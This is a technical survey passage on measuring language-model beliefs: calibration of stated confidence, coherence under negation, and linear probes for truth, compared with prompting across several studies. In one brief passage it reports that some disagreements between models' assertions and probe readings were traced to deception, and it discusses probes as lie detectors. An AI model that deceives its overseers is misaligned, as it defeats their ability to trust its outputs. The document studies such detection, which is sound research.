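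A low ECE after recalibration can mean little, as results for GPT-5-mini show. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) collected the confidence the model stated when labelling texts. On Humicroedit, a dataset about humour in edited news headlines, the ECE was 0.33 and the Brier score 0.34. Platt scaling, which shifts and stretches the confidences to fit labelled examples, reduced the ECE to 0.03 but the Brier score only to 0.235.

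A second repair in the same study, which adjusted only the temperature, suggests why. It left an ECE of 0.136 and a Brier score of 0.251, almost exactly what a constant confidence of 50% would give if the model were right 36% or 64% of the time. In either case, using the model's average accuracy as the confidence for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.23, and Platt scaling did no better. After Platt scaling, the confidences matched the model's accuracy on average but seem to have carried almost no information about which labels to trust.

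### Coherence under negation and rephrasing

A calibration test needs labelled statements, whereas a coherence test only needs related ones. For a statement $\phi$, let $q(\phi)$ be the probability of "true" after excluding "neither":

$$q(\phi) = \frac{G(\text{true})}{G(\text{true}) + G(\text{false})}$$

If $q$ is a degree of belief, then for a negation $\neg\phi$ and a paraphrase $\phi'$ it should satisfy

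$$q(\phi) + q(\neg\phi) = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad q(\phi) = q(\phi')$$

Suppose a model gives 0.85 to "The city of Agadir is located in Morocco" and 0.35 to "The city of Agadir is not located in Morocco". The sum is 1.20, so the two numbers can't both be degrees of belief. A preference for the answer "true" would explain the excess. If the preference adds the same amount $b$ to both margins, and the content adds $s$ to one and subtracts it from the other, then

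$$s = \frac{m(\phi) - m(\neg\phi)}{2} \qquad\qquad b = \frac{m(\phi) + m(\neg\phi)}{2}$$

The margins here are 1.73 and −0.62, which gives $b = 0.56$ and $s = 1.18$. Without the preference, the model would give the statement a probability of 0.76 and its negation 0.24. This correction requires no labels or guess about how many statements are true, but it assumes that the model interprets "not" correctly and that its preference is equally strong for both sentences.

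The test has little value for statements about invented entities. If a model puts 0.90 on "neither" and 0.05 on each of the other labels for both a statement and its negation, $q$ is 0.5 for each and the sum is 1, whatever the model has learned. A sum near 0 isn't always an error either, because on one reading of "not", Russell's analysis makes both sentences false. A better check is whether the model gives "neither" the same probability for a statement and its negation.

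In Villuri and colleagues' logic experiment, Qwen3-0.6B mostly answered YES to both a question and its negation. Each YES means a probability above 0.5, so the two probabilities add up to more than 1, when degrees of belief should add up to exactly 1. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's shuffling of the option numbers is closer to a paraphrase test, since the content stays the same. But shuffling leaves the wording of the statement unchanged, so a model could handle shuffled options and still fail on paraphrases, or the reverse.

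Negation has also reduced the accuracy of probes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe their earlier work on a probe whose original data contained sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but no negated ones. The probe's accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negations, even if they had trained it on other negated sentences.

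Passing the test supports reading the probabilities as degrees of belief much less strongly than failing it counts against that reading. A model that gives 0.5 to everything is perfectly coherent, and so is one that gives 0.05 to every true statement and 0.95 to its negation. Herrmann and Levinstein add that many properties other than truth behave coherently under negation, such as whether most people in the West believe the statement.

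### What someone believes and what is so

Some statements are about beliefs. "Ptolemy believed that the Sun orbits the Earth" is true, although the belief is false. A model that responds to the embedded claim could answer "false", and its option probabilities would then apply to that claim instead of the full statement.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, studied how well models keep facts, beliefs and knowledge apart. They published an extended version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, covering 24 models and 13,000 questions. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release about the article, gives these averages:

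| | Models from before GPT-4o (May 2024) | GPT-4o and later models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop in acknowledging "I believe that …" when the belief is false | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop in acknowledging "Mary believes that …" when the belief is false | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The models often corrected the user's mistake when asked only whether the user held the belief. In newer models, this error had almost disappeared when the belief was attributed to a third person, so it can't come from a general inability to represent false beliefs. Training models to be helpful may encourage them to correct users who appear mistaken, though these averages don't establish that.

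The study concerns beliefs that people hold and doesn't test whether a model has any of its own. Its practical lesson for option probabilities is that presenting a statement as the user's belief can make the question ambiguous. In "I believe that Bissau is in Congo. Is this correct?", "this" could mean the location or the belief. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's prompt avoids the ambiguity by presenting the statement on its own.

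### Standards for attributing beliefs

Economists elicit degrees of belief from people by paying them for accurate forecasts. Someone who reports a probability $x$ for a claim might receive $1 - (1-x)^2$ dollars if the claim is true and $1 - x^2$ if it is false. A person who is 80% sure expects 84 cents for honestly reporting 0.8 and only 80 cents for reporting 1. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that one can't pay a language model and that it might not care about money. Pretraining scores a model's probabilities in a comparable way, but as forecasts of text rather than of whether claims are true.

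Some critics conclude that a system trained to predict sequences can't have beliefs at all. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth in at least some matters. A model might likewise track the truth because this helps it predict text. Whether any model does so is an empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for answering it, each of which a model can meet to varying degrees.

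They wrote the standards for representations inside a model, read with a tool such as a probe. They chose to look inside because models offer little behaviour to go on, while researchers can inspect and alter every number in the network. Three of the standards nevertheless translate into tests of option probabilities:

| Standard | What it requires | Test on option probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly right on questions where the model should have the answer | Brier score on well-settled facts |
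| Coherence | Consistent across negations, combinations and paraphrases | $q(\phi) + q(\neg\phi) = 1$, and similar checks |
| Uniformity | One way of reading off beliefs works for every subject | The same cut-off and temperature for cities, medicines and word meanings |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | No direct test |

Accuracy is a suitable test only for some questions. Nobody can score a model on whether humans have free will, and a low score on obscure facts may mean that the model lacked the information. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, since a model trained on misleading text could reasonably believe falsehoods. They kept accuracy because reasonableness is much harder to test and true beliefs better explain why models perform well.

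Coherence requirements apply to conjunctions as well as negations. A model's probability for "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" shouldn't exceed its probability for either half, and reversing the halves shouldn't change the probability of the whole statement.

The evidence so far is unfavourable on uniformity. The reading procedure is the same for every subject, but the resulting probabilities aren't comparable across subjects if each has its own offset. Bhatt and Ivanova's bias corrections, for example, seldom carried over from one dataset to another. Probes have a similar problem. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work on statements about cities in which the direction separating true from false differed between affirmative and negated statements.

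Option probabilities fall short as evidence of belief because a belief is supposed to help determine what a model writes, and an option probability is already part of the output. One could check whether the probability predicts other behaviour. For example, a model that gives a high probability to "Umbrellas keep people dry" should recommend an umbrella over a newspaper to someone going out in the rain. If it does, both answers may draw on the same stored information, or the model may have learned each one separately. To find out which, one would have to change the suspected representation inside the network and see whether the recommendation changes too.

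## Probes trained on the same true, false and neither statements

To find out whether a model stores a judgement about a statement in its hidden states, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a statement's label from a hidden state. They run labelled statements through the model, save the hidden state of a chosen token at a chosen layer, and fit the probe to the saved states and their labels. The model stays unchanged. To classify a new statement, they apply the probe to its hidden state at the same token position and layer.

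Most probes for truth are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$\text{score}(h) = h_1\theta_1 + h_2\theta_2 + \dots + h_d\theta_d + \beta$$

The weights $\theta$ define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far a statement's hidden state lies along it. In a two-class probe, a positive score means "true" and a negative score means "false".

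Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained five kinds of linear probe on the same statements about cities, medicines and word meanings that they used for zero-shot prompting. Each topic had 3,849 to 4,717 training statements and 1,727 to 2,155 test statements.

### The mean-difference probe and TTPD

The mean-difference probe, which Marks and Tegmark introduced in *The Geometry of Truth* (2024), averages the hidden states of the true statements and of the false statements separately. Its direction runs from the false average to the true average, and its constant is set so that the classification changes from false to true halfway between them.

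In an invented example with only two numbers per hidden state, the true statements average (3, 2) and the false ones average (1, 1). The direction is the difference, (2, 1). The true average scores 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 and the false average scores 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3, so the switching point is halfway between them, at 5.5. A new statement at (2.5, 1) scores 6, which is above 5.5, so the probe labels it true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's version also gives less weight to directions in which statements with the same label differ widely.

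A single direction can fail on negated statements. A probe trained on affirmative sentences might detect whether the model associates a city with a country. "The city of Riga is not located in Latvia" is false, even though it contains the same association as its affirmative version.

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) introduced TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), which learns two directions. One separates true statements from false ones, and the other separates affirmative statements from negated ones. A classifier then combines a statement's scores along the two directions into a verdict. Each training statement therefore needs a second label for whether it is negated.

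Both probes use only the last token's hidden state. The model computes that state from the whole statement, so it could contain a judgement of the whole.

### How a two-class probe can answer "neither"

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained these probes only on true and false statements, then used conformal prediction to add "neither" as a third answer. Conformal prediction turns a score into a set of plausible labels. It requires labelled statements kept out of training.

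For each of these held-out statements, the method notes how far the score lies on the correct side of the switching point, counting the wrong side as negative. It then finds the distance $c$ that 90% of the statements exceed. For a new statement with score $s$, it keeps labels by this rule (a slight simplification of the published procedure):

$$\text{keep "true" if } s > c, \qquad \text{keep "false" if } -s > c$$

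The verdict is the remaining label if exactly one remains, and "neither" if none or both remain. With $c = 0.8$, a score of 2.1 gives "true", −1.5 gives "false", and 0.3 leaves no label, so the verdict is "neither".

On average, the resulting set contains the right label at least 90% of the time if the new statements resemble the held-out ones. This guarantee is weaker than calibration, and it doesn't cover statements labelled "neither", because the held-out set for a two-class probe contains none.

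The rule produces "neither" only in a band around the switching point, between $-|c|$ and $|c|$, so it always labels a neither statement with an extreme score as true or false. The width of the band depends on the probe's accuracy. If the probe labels exactly 90% of the held-out statements correctly, $c$ is 0 and the probe never outputs "neither". On the word meanings, a probe with that accuracy and no "neither" labels would have an MCC of about 0.41. The mean-difference probe averaged 0.40, so part of its weakness may come from the way the researchers converted two labels into three.

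### sAwMIL and the position of the answer

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), is designed with three classes and uses every token of the statement. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" can't be judged true or false before the word "Latvia". The model's judgement might appear at that word and fade by the full stop, which is the only token a last-token probe uses.

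Multiple-instance learning suits this case because it needs a label only for a group of items, called a bag. Here the bag is a statement and the items are its tokens. To build a probe for "true", the researchers assume that a true statement has at least one token with a sign of truth and that other statements have none. Training has three stages:

1. A support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups, learns from whole bags. It pushes every token of the other statements to the negative side. For true statements, it constrains only the average over the tokens. If one token in a bag of eight is positive and seven are negative, the average label is (1 − 7)/8 = −0.75, so the classifier requires an average score of at least about −0.75.
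2. The researchers score all the tokens of the true statements. Tokens that score near the top and belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia", get a positive label. All the others get a negative one.
3. An ordinary SVM learns from the individual tokens with their new labels.

They repeat this for "false" and for "neither", then fit a softmax step that turns the three scores into three probabilities. Conformal prediction here uses how far each label's probability lies above or below the highest of the others. With probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, it would typically keep only the first label. With 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, it might keep two, in which case the probe abstains. Abstaining is different from the verdict "neither", which has its own direction.

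As a simpler comparison, the researchers also trained a three-class SVM on the last token alone, without conformal prediction.

### Scores on the same topic and across topics

Averaging the published MCC scores over the 16 models gives this comparison for training and testing on the same topic:

| Method | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
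| Mean difference with conformal prediction | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| TTPD with conformal prediction | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Three-class SVM, last token | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| sAwMIL, statements with a verdict only | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| sAwMIL, all statements | 0.963 | 0.790 | 0.868 |

Every probe beats prompting on these statements, the three-class probes by a wide margin. The two-class probes lose the most points on neither statements, which they often label true or false with high confidence. A probe that labeled every true and false statement correctly but split the neither statements evenly between those two labels would score only 0.66 on cities and 0.77 on medicines, so the mean-difference probe, which scores 0.68 on cities, may separate true from false very well.

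Two-class probes do worse than prompting when they are applied to a whole sentence. In this test, the verdict is the label with the highest score at any token. On cities, the mean-difference probe's average falls from 0.68 to 0.08 because it gives confident scores to words such as "the" and "of". The three-class SVM's average drops to 0.49, while sAwMIL's scores barely change. The test favours sAwMIL, the only probe trained on all the tokens, but it matters for any use where nobody has marked the end of a claim.

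A probe for truth should also work on topics absent from its training data. These are sAwMIL's mean scores, without abstentions:

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.963 | 0.624 | 0.633 |
| Medicines | 0.818 | 0.790 | 0.698 |
| Word meanings | 0.896 | 0.723 | 0.868 |

Word meanings seem to make the best training set, perhaps because they cover the widest range of subjects. Transfer was better for chat models, which averaged 0.77, than for base models, which averaged 0.68. The mean-difference probe averaged only 0.22 on new topics after training on cities, 0.21 after medicines and 0.43 after word meanings, even when it read just the last token. Zero-shot prompting averaged 0.21, 0.28 and 0.37 on the same pairs of topics, so the trained probe had little or no advantage there.

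### Are the scores comparable?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad treat abstentions in three ways. For two-class probes, they count an uncertain case as a "neither" verdict, which can be correct. For zero-shot prompting, their charts use the weighted MCC, which lowers the score for every abstention. For sAwMIL with conformal prediction, they compute the MCC only on statements that received a verdict, so abstaining on hard statements can raise the score.

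This changes the comparison between the two best probes. The three-class SVM has no conformal step and has to label everything. When sAwMIL also labels everything, its averages are slightly lower than the SVM's on all three topics. On new topics it keeps a lead, but a much smaller one:

| Trained on | SVM, last token | sAwMIL, all statements | sAwMIL, statements with a verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
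| Cities | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Medicines | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Word meanings | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Most of sAwMIL's apparent advantage on new topics comes from abstaining on some statements. Abstaining is useful if a user can send those statements to a person, but judging how useful requires knowing the abstention rate. sAwMIL's best-supported advantage is that its verdicts remain accurate when it is applied to the whole sentence.

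The choice of layer also raises the probes' scores, because the researchers report the layer with the highest MCC for every model and test set. Choosing among dozens of layers by test score somewhat inflates the result, and the effect could be larger for transfer between topics. Among the probes trained on cities for the biomedical model Llama3-Med42-8B, the one that did best on medicines used a layer 90% of the way through the network, while the one that did best on word meanings used a layer 45% of the way through. Someone without labels for the new topic would not know which to use.

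Unlike the probes, prompting uses no labelled statements, no choice of layer and no information about where the claim ends. The probes therefore do better both because the hidden states contain information that the answers lack and because the probes are trained on thousands of labels. Using some of the same labels to correct the option probabilities for label bias might close part of the gap.

### Truth or unfamiliarity

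Only the neither statements contain invented names, so a probe could identify them by unfamiliarity alone, and its success would not show that the model represents these claims as undecided. For medicines, the researchers also removed real drugs and diseases whose names never occur in common collections of text, which makes familiarity match the label even more closely.

Detecting invented names raises a classifier's score a lot in this test. A classifier that recognised every neither statement and guessed between true and false for the rest would have an MCC of 0.42 on cities, 0.30 on medicines and 0.55 on word meanings. Zero-shot prompting averages 0.44, 0.29 and 0.13, so this guessing classifier would roughly match it on cities and medicines and beat it on word meanings.

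sAwMIL does much better than this and must also separate true from false. If it recognised every neither statement, its scores would correspond to roughly 97% accuracy on the true and false statements about cities and 85% on those about medicines and word meanings. Unfamiliarity could explain the "neither" class but not the whole result.

The probe's training data may even include some of the test names. The researchers kept each pair of names, such as Staakess and Marbate, within one part of the data, but a single name can occur in several pairs. They made 876 pairs of cities and countries from 219 invented cities, about four per city, so most invented cities in the test set probably also appear in the training set with another country. A classifier that had only memorised names would recognise these cities.

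This can't explain the transfer between topics, where the names are new, and it should matter little for word meanings, where the researchers had 3,305 invented words to use. But a general sign of unfamiliarity would transfer between topics. None of the six methods in the study is a text-only baseline, trained on the same statements without hidden states, which would show how much the spelling and repetition of names contribute. The probability the model gives to the tokens of each name would be a useful second baseline, since improbable names alone might be enough to identify the third class. Real but obscure facts would test the probe more directly, as would the fictional statements that Dies and colleagues found far from the invented ones.

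The same issue affects Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's conclusion that models do not represent truth and falsehood as two ends of a single axis. They draw this conclusion because the probes for "true" and "false" did not point in exactly opposite directions. But each probe also had to exclude "neither" statements, which can by itself keep the directions from being exactly opposite.

Suppose hidden states have one axis for truth and one for familiarity, with true statements at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and invented ones at (0, −1). Truth and falsehood are opposites on the first axis. The direction from the average of the other two groups to the true group is (1.5, 1), and the corresponding direction for the false group is (−1.5, 1). The cosine of the angle between these directions is −0.38, whereas exact opposites have a cosine of −1. The observed angle is therefore compatible with a single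 truth axis and a separate familiarity axis.

### Changing the hidden states

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether a model uses what a probe finds, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad cut a statement off just before its ending, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the last token's hidden state forwards or backwards along the probe's direction. They then took the difference between the effect on the probability of the correct ending and the effect on the probability of a random ending of the same length, which removes changes that affect all endings alike.

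At the larger of two shift sizes, the difference was statistically significant in 41 of 48 combinations of model and topic for sAwMIL, 40 for TTPD, 34 for the SVM and 24 for the mean-difference probe. The standardised effects were 0.44, 0.41, 0.33 and 0.16, respectively. sAwMIL's lead over TTPD is too small to be meaningful, since their confidence intervals largely overlap.

These results suggest that the directions affect what a model writes, which accuracy alone can't establish. They don't show that a shift towards "true" always favours the correct ending, because the main measure ignores the sign of the effect, so a shift that made correct endings less likely would count equally. The experiment measures how the model completes a statement, and a direction could affect that without affecting how the model judges a finished statement.

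### The objection from negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann argued that probes had not found the models' beliefs, even where the probes' accuracy was high. They trained a probe, a small neural network with several layers, on hidden states of the model LLaMA-30B. Most versions of the probe did worse than chance on negated sentences, and even training them on the affirmative version of every test sentence helped little. Levinstein and Herrmann describe this drop in accuracy in their later paper on belief standards.

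A probe that does worse than chance on negations has learned something that stays roughly the same when adding "not" reverses a statement's truth. Levinstein and Herrmann also tried a method that uses no labels. It looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to 1. The probabilities did add up to nearly 1, but the method's accuracy was only 50% to 57%.

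Part of their objection would remain even if probes handled negation perfectly. People can label only statements they already know to be true or false. On such statements, a probe for "true" and a probe for "commonly believed" would give almost the same answers, so a researcher can't tell from the training data which one they have built. The two probes would differ on questions that people can't answer or have answered wrongly, where a probe would be most useful.

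TTPD is a probe designed to handle negated statements. When it read the last token, its average MCC on new topics was 0.36 after training on cities, 0.50 after medicines and 0.62 after word meanings, well above the mean-difference probe's scores. However, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained all their probes on about equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, so their results do not show whether a direction learned from affirmative statements alone would also work on negated ones.

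Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested exactly this and blamed the models for the earlier failures. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about one of six topics, such as animals, cities or inventors, and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a transfer as successful if the AUC exceeded 0.5:

| Models | Topics with successful transfer |
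|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chat | 6 of 6 |

The four kinds of probe performed almost equally well from the chat version of Llama-2-13B upwards. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that simple probes can find this representation when it is consistent.

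The trend supports Bao and colleagues, but an AUC just above 0.5 is only slightly better than chance, which is a very low standard for a lie detector. The AUC also ignores the score at which a probe switches from "false" to "true", so a probe could succeed on Bao and colleagues' measure and still fail on accuracy, which Levinstein and Herrmann used. The new tests also didn't include LLaMA-30B, the model behind the original objection.

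Bao and colleagues also tested statements joined by "and" or "or", using Llama-3.1-8B and probes trained on single statements. The single facts had all appeared in training, so the test was whether the model had combined them. All the probes exceeded an AUC of 0.5 on every topic, though "or" statements were clearly harder on three of the six.

Another of their experiments tested whether a probe creates the distinction it detects. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained the probes again on statements about animals. The AUC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the distinction must come from what the model learned in training. But the probes could give the same results on a model that had learned only which claims about animals people commonly make.

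## What probes add when compared on equal terms

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's best probes scored far higher than zero-shot prompting, but only the probes learned from labelled statements. Research on probes often makes the stronger claim that hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones better than any score computed from the outputs. A fair test of this claim compares both methods on the same items with the same metric, and uses the best output score available.

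### Predicting which written answers are wrong

*Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), an early study of this gap, compared models' factual assertions with the answers of probes trained on their internal states. It traced the disagreements to what it called confabulation, heterogeneity and, in a small number of cases, deception. Most disagreements seemed to arise because the output and the probe reached their answers in different ways, not because of a hidden intent to give a wrong answer.

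In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four Mistral and Llama models write free-form answers to questions from ten datasets. They labelled each answer right or wrong and trained linear probes to predict the label from hidden states. They compared the probes with three kinds of output score: the average or lowest logit among the answer's tokens, similar scores based on probabilities, and P(True), for which the model judges its own answer.

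The probes worked best on the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The AUCs below are for the two chat models on three of the datasets:

| Model and questions | Best output score | Probe on the question, before any answer | Probe on the answer itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, pronouns | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
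| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B, pronouns | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The pronoun questions come from Winobias, a test of gender bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to. On these questions, a probe could predict many of the errors before the model had written anything, and more than half of the probes' lead over the output scores was already present at the end of the question. The probe may have learned which kinds of question the model gets wrong, which requires labels but no information about the particular answer.

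An AUC computed across many questions doesn't show whether a probe can tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question, or only easy questions from hard ones. A probe that gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.2 to every answer to a hard one will have a high AUC, because most answers to easy questions are right, even though it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score.

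Orgad and colleagues therefore also used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. On trivia questions where the model usually gave a wrong answer, or alternated between a right and a wrong one, choosing with the probe raised accuracy by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points. They compared this with the model's default answer, a random choice and the most frequent answer. The experiment shows that the probe can find right answers that a majority vote misses. Because none of the comparison methods uses P(True) or the answer's logits, it doesn't show that the outputs lack the information needed to find those answers.

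The probes' lead also depended on having labels from the same dataset. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, its AUC was usually above 0.5 but rarely higher than the AUC of the lowest answer-token logit, which needs no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness rather than a universal one.

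### Ranking a thousand answers to the same question

The most direct evidence for hidden knowledge comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They measured knowledge separately for each question, by pairing every right answer with every wrong one:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

This is close to an AUC computed within a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure. A signal that marks a whole question as easy or hard can't raise $K$, because it affects all the answers equally.

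The researchers used about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, books' authors, musicians' record labels and products' manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from the model. For 64% of the questions, the reference answer wasn't in the sample, so they added it. Another language model labelled the answers. The output scores were the probability of writing the answer, the same probability corrected for length, and P(True).

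One question asked Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
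| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks both right answers highest but gives neither a probability above 0.5, so with the usual cut-off it would label all six answers as wrong. A trained probe, like a model's outputs, can rank answers well and still have a bad cut-off.

P(True) was the best output score in all 12 combinations of model and question type, and the probe beat it every time. On average, the probe's $K$ was 40% higher. The lead was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. These percentages are relative, so if P(True) ordered half of the pairs correctly, a 40% lead would mean the probe ordered 70% correctly.

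A constant offset can't explain this gap, since it doesn't affect the ranking, but the probe's training labels might explain part of it. The probe learned from 2,000 questions of the same four types, with one right and one wrong answer to each, while the output scores had no training. The formal definition of hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out* requires a probe to beat every possible output score, but the experiment tested only three. A fairer comparison would pit the probe against a combination of those three scores, with weights fitted on the same 2,000 questions.

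The wording of P(True) may also have mattered. Gekhman and colleagues asked the model to answer "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect, and Villuri and colleagues found that letters can badly disturb a ranking that is good when the answers are words. Repeating the comparison with "True" and "False" as answers would show whether the letters made P(True) perform worse.

One result is harder to attribute to a weak baseline. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate, although the model hadn't written a right answer in 1,000 attempts. The model was extremely unlikely to write these reference answers, so the probe can't have ranked them first by favouring likely answers.

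The probe's practical gain was modest. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and choosing with the probe raised it to 23.7%. When the reference answer was always included among the candidates, the probe reached 32.0%, but including it requires already knowing the answer. Judging statements avoids this problem because the user supplies the claim, so the model doesn't have to generate it.

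### The margin as an untrained probe

In a two-option test, the model's own margin has the same form as a linear probe. If $h$ is the final hidden state and $w_{\text{YES}}$ and $w_{\text{NO}}$ are the unembedding weights for the two answers, the margin is

$$m = (w_{\text{YES}} - w_{\text{NO}}) \cdot h$$

The model's training fixed the weights that produce the margin, whereas a researcher fits a probe's weights to labels and can also choose an earlier layer. The margin can't contain more information about a statement than the hidden state it is computed from, and a YES or NO can't contain more than the margin. A well-trained probe should therefore do somewhat better, and the experiment has to measure by how much.

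Villuri and colleagues measured this in their logic task. They tested the probe, like the fitted threshold, on logical structures left out of its training:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 95% interval for the lead | 0.057 to 0.096 | 0.001 to 0.019 | 0.000 to 0.019 |

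The probe used about 1,160 labelled conclusions for each test, while the margin used none. Even so, most of the information the probe could find was already in the model's outputs. The smallest model always answered YES, so comparing the probe with those answers would instead have shown a gap between chance and near-perfect performance.

The leads at 4B and 8B are small partly because an AUC of 0.98 leaves little room for improvement. The probe still reduced the share of pairs in the wrong order by nearly half, from about 2% to 1.1%, so a lead of 0.01 could matter to someone who needs very few errors. At 0.6B, it reduced the share from 11.3% to 3.6%.

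The probe was more accurate than Qwen3-4B's written answers (95.0% against 93.2%), but it also made new mistakes. The model judged 82 of the 1,200 conclusions wrongly in its written answers, and the probe got 52 of these right. Since the probe misjudged about 60 conclusions in total, about 30 of them must have been ones that the model judged correctly.

### Badly thresholded, hidden or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the margin with a probe can show where the information was lost. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases:

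| Case | Margin's ranking | Probe's ranking | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is in the outputs but badly thresholded | good | good | Move the switching point |
| The answer is only in the hidden states | near chance | good | Use the hidden states |
| The answer is absent | near chance | near chance | None of these |

"Absent" here means that no linear probe can find the answer at any layer, though a more complex classifier might still find something. Real models can also fall between the cases. Qwen3-0.6B's failure on the logic task was mostly due to thresholding, but its probe's lead of 0.076 shows that some information remained in the hidden states. The diagnosis requires labels, because an AUC can't be computed without them.

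A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a probe has detected the result of a logical inference. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them. Without premises, it reached 0.933 on negated conclusions, which often sound implausible by themselves. Some other invalid conclusions used the same words and only swapped who did what to whom. On these, the probe's AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so it was evidently also using the inference.

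Villuri and colleagues designed a second task so that plausibility would give no cue to the right answer. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the model has to say whether a proposed final position is right. Every wrong position is the correct end of another path with the same number of moves. True and false positions therefore look alike, and a probe given only the position had an AUC of exactly 0.500.

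| Length of path | Margin | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| 4 to 6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 |

Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every question, on both the shorter and longer paths. Villuri and colleagues classify the answer as absent on the longer paths, although the probe was still slightly above chance. This result is a useful check on the method, because a probe that found an answer wherever it was trained could not show whether the model had one. On the shorter paths, the model seems to have computed part of the answer, and the probe's lead of 0.118 was larger than in the logic task.

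The probe's lead may therefore depend on how well a model has mastered a task as well as on the model's size. When the model can't do the task, neither method has any knowledge to detect, and when the task is easy, the outputs already contain nearly all the information a probe could use. Probes would then help most on tasks the model has partly mastered. The large gap in *Inside-Out* fits this pattern, since the models' default answers there were right only about a fifth of the time. But the two studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm it.

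### What the text of an answer already reveals

A probe can also score well because right and wrong answers are written differently. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions instead of judging proposed ones, then trained a simple classifier on ten visible features of the text, such as length, format and completeness. In transfer tests, this classifier matched the probes when the labels came from keyword matching, with an AUC of 0.870 against 0.856.

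More careful labels increased the visible features' lead over the probe. When two frontier language models judged the conclusions again, the share counted as correct under the stricter standard fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. For the 4B model, the visible features then reached 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The tested models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which can be recognised without access to hidden states. For predictions made before the model had written anything, four measures of a problem's difficulty, including the number of premises, also beat every probe in transfer.

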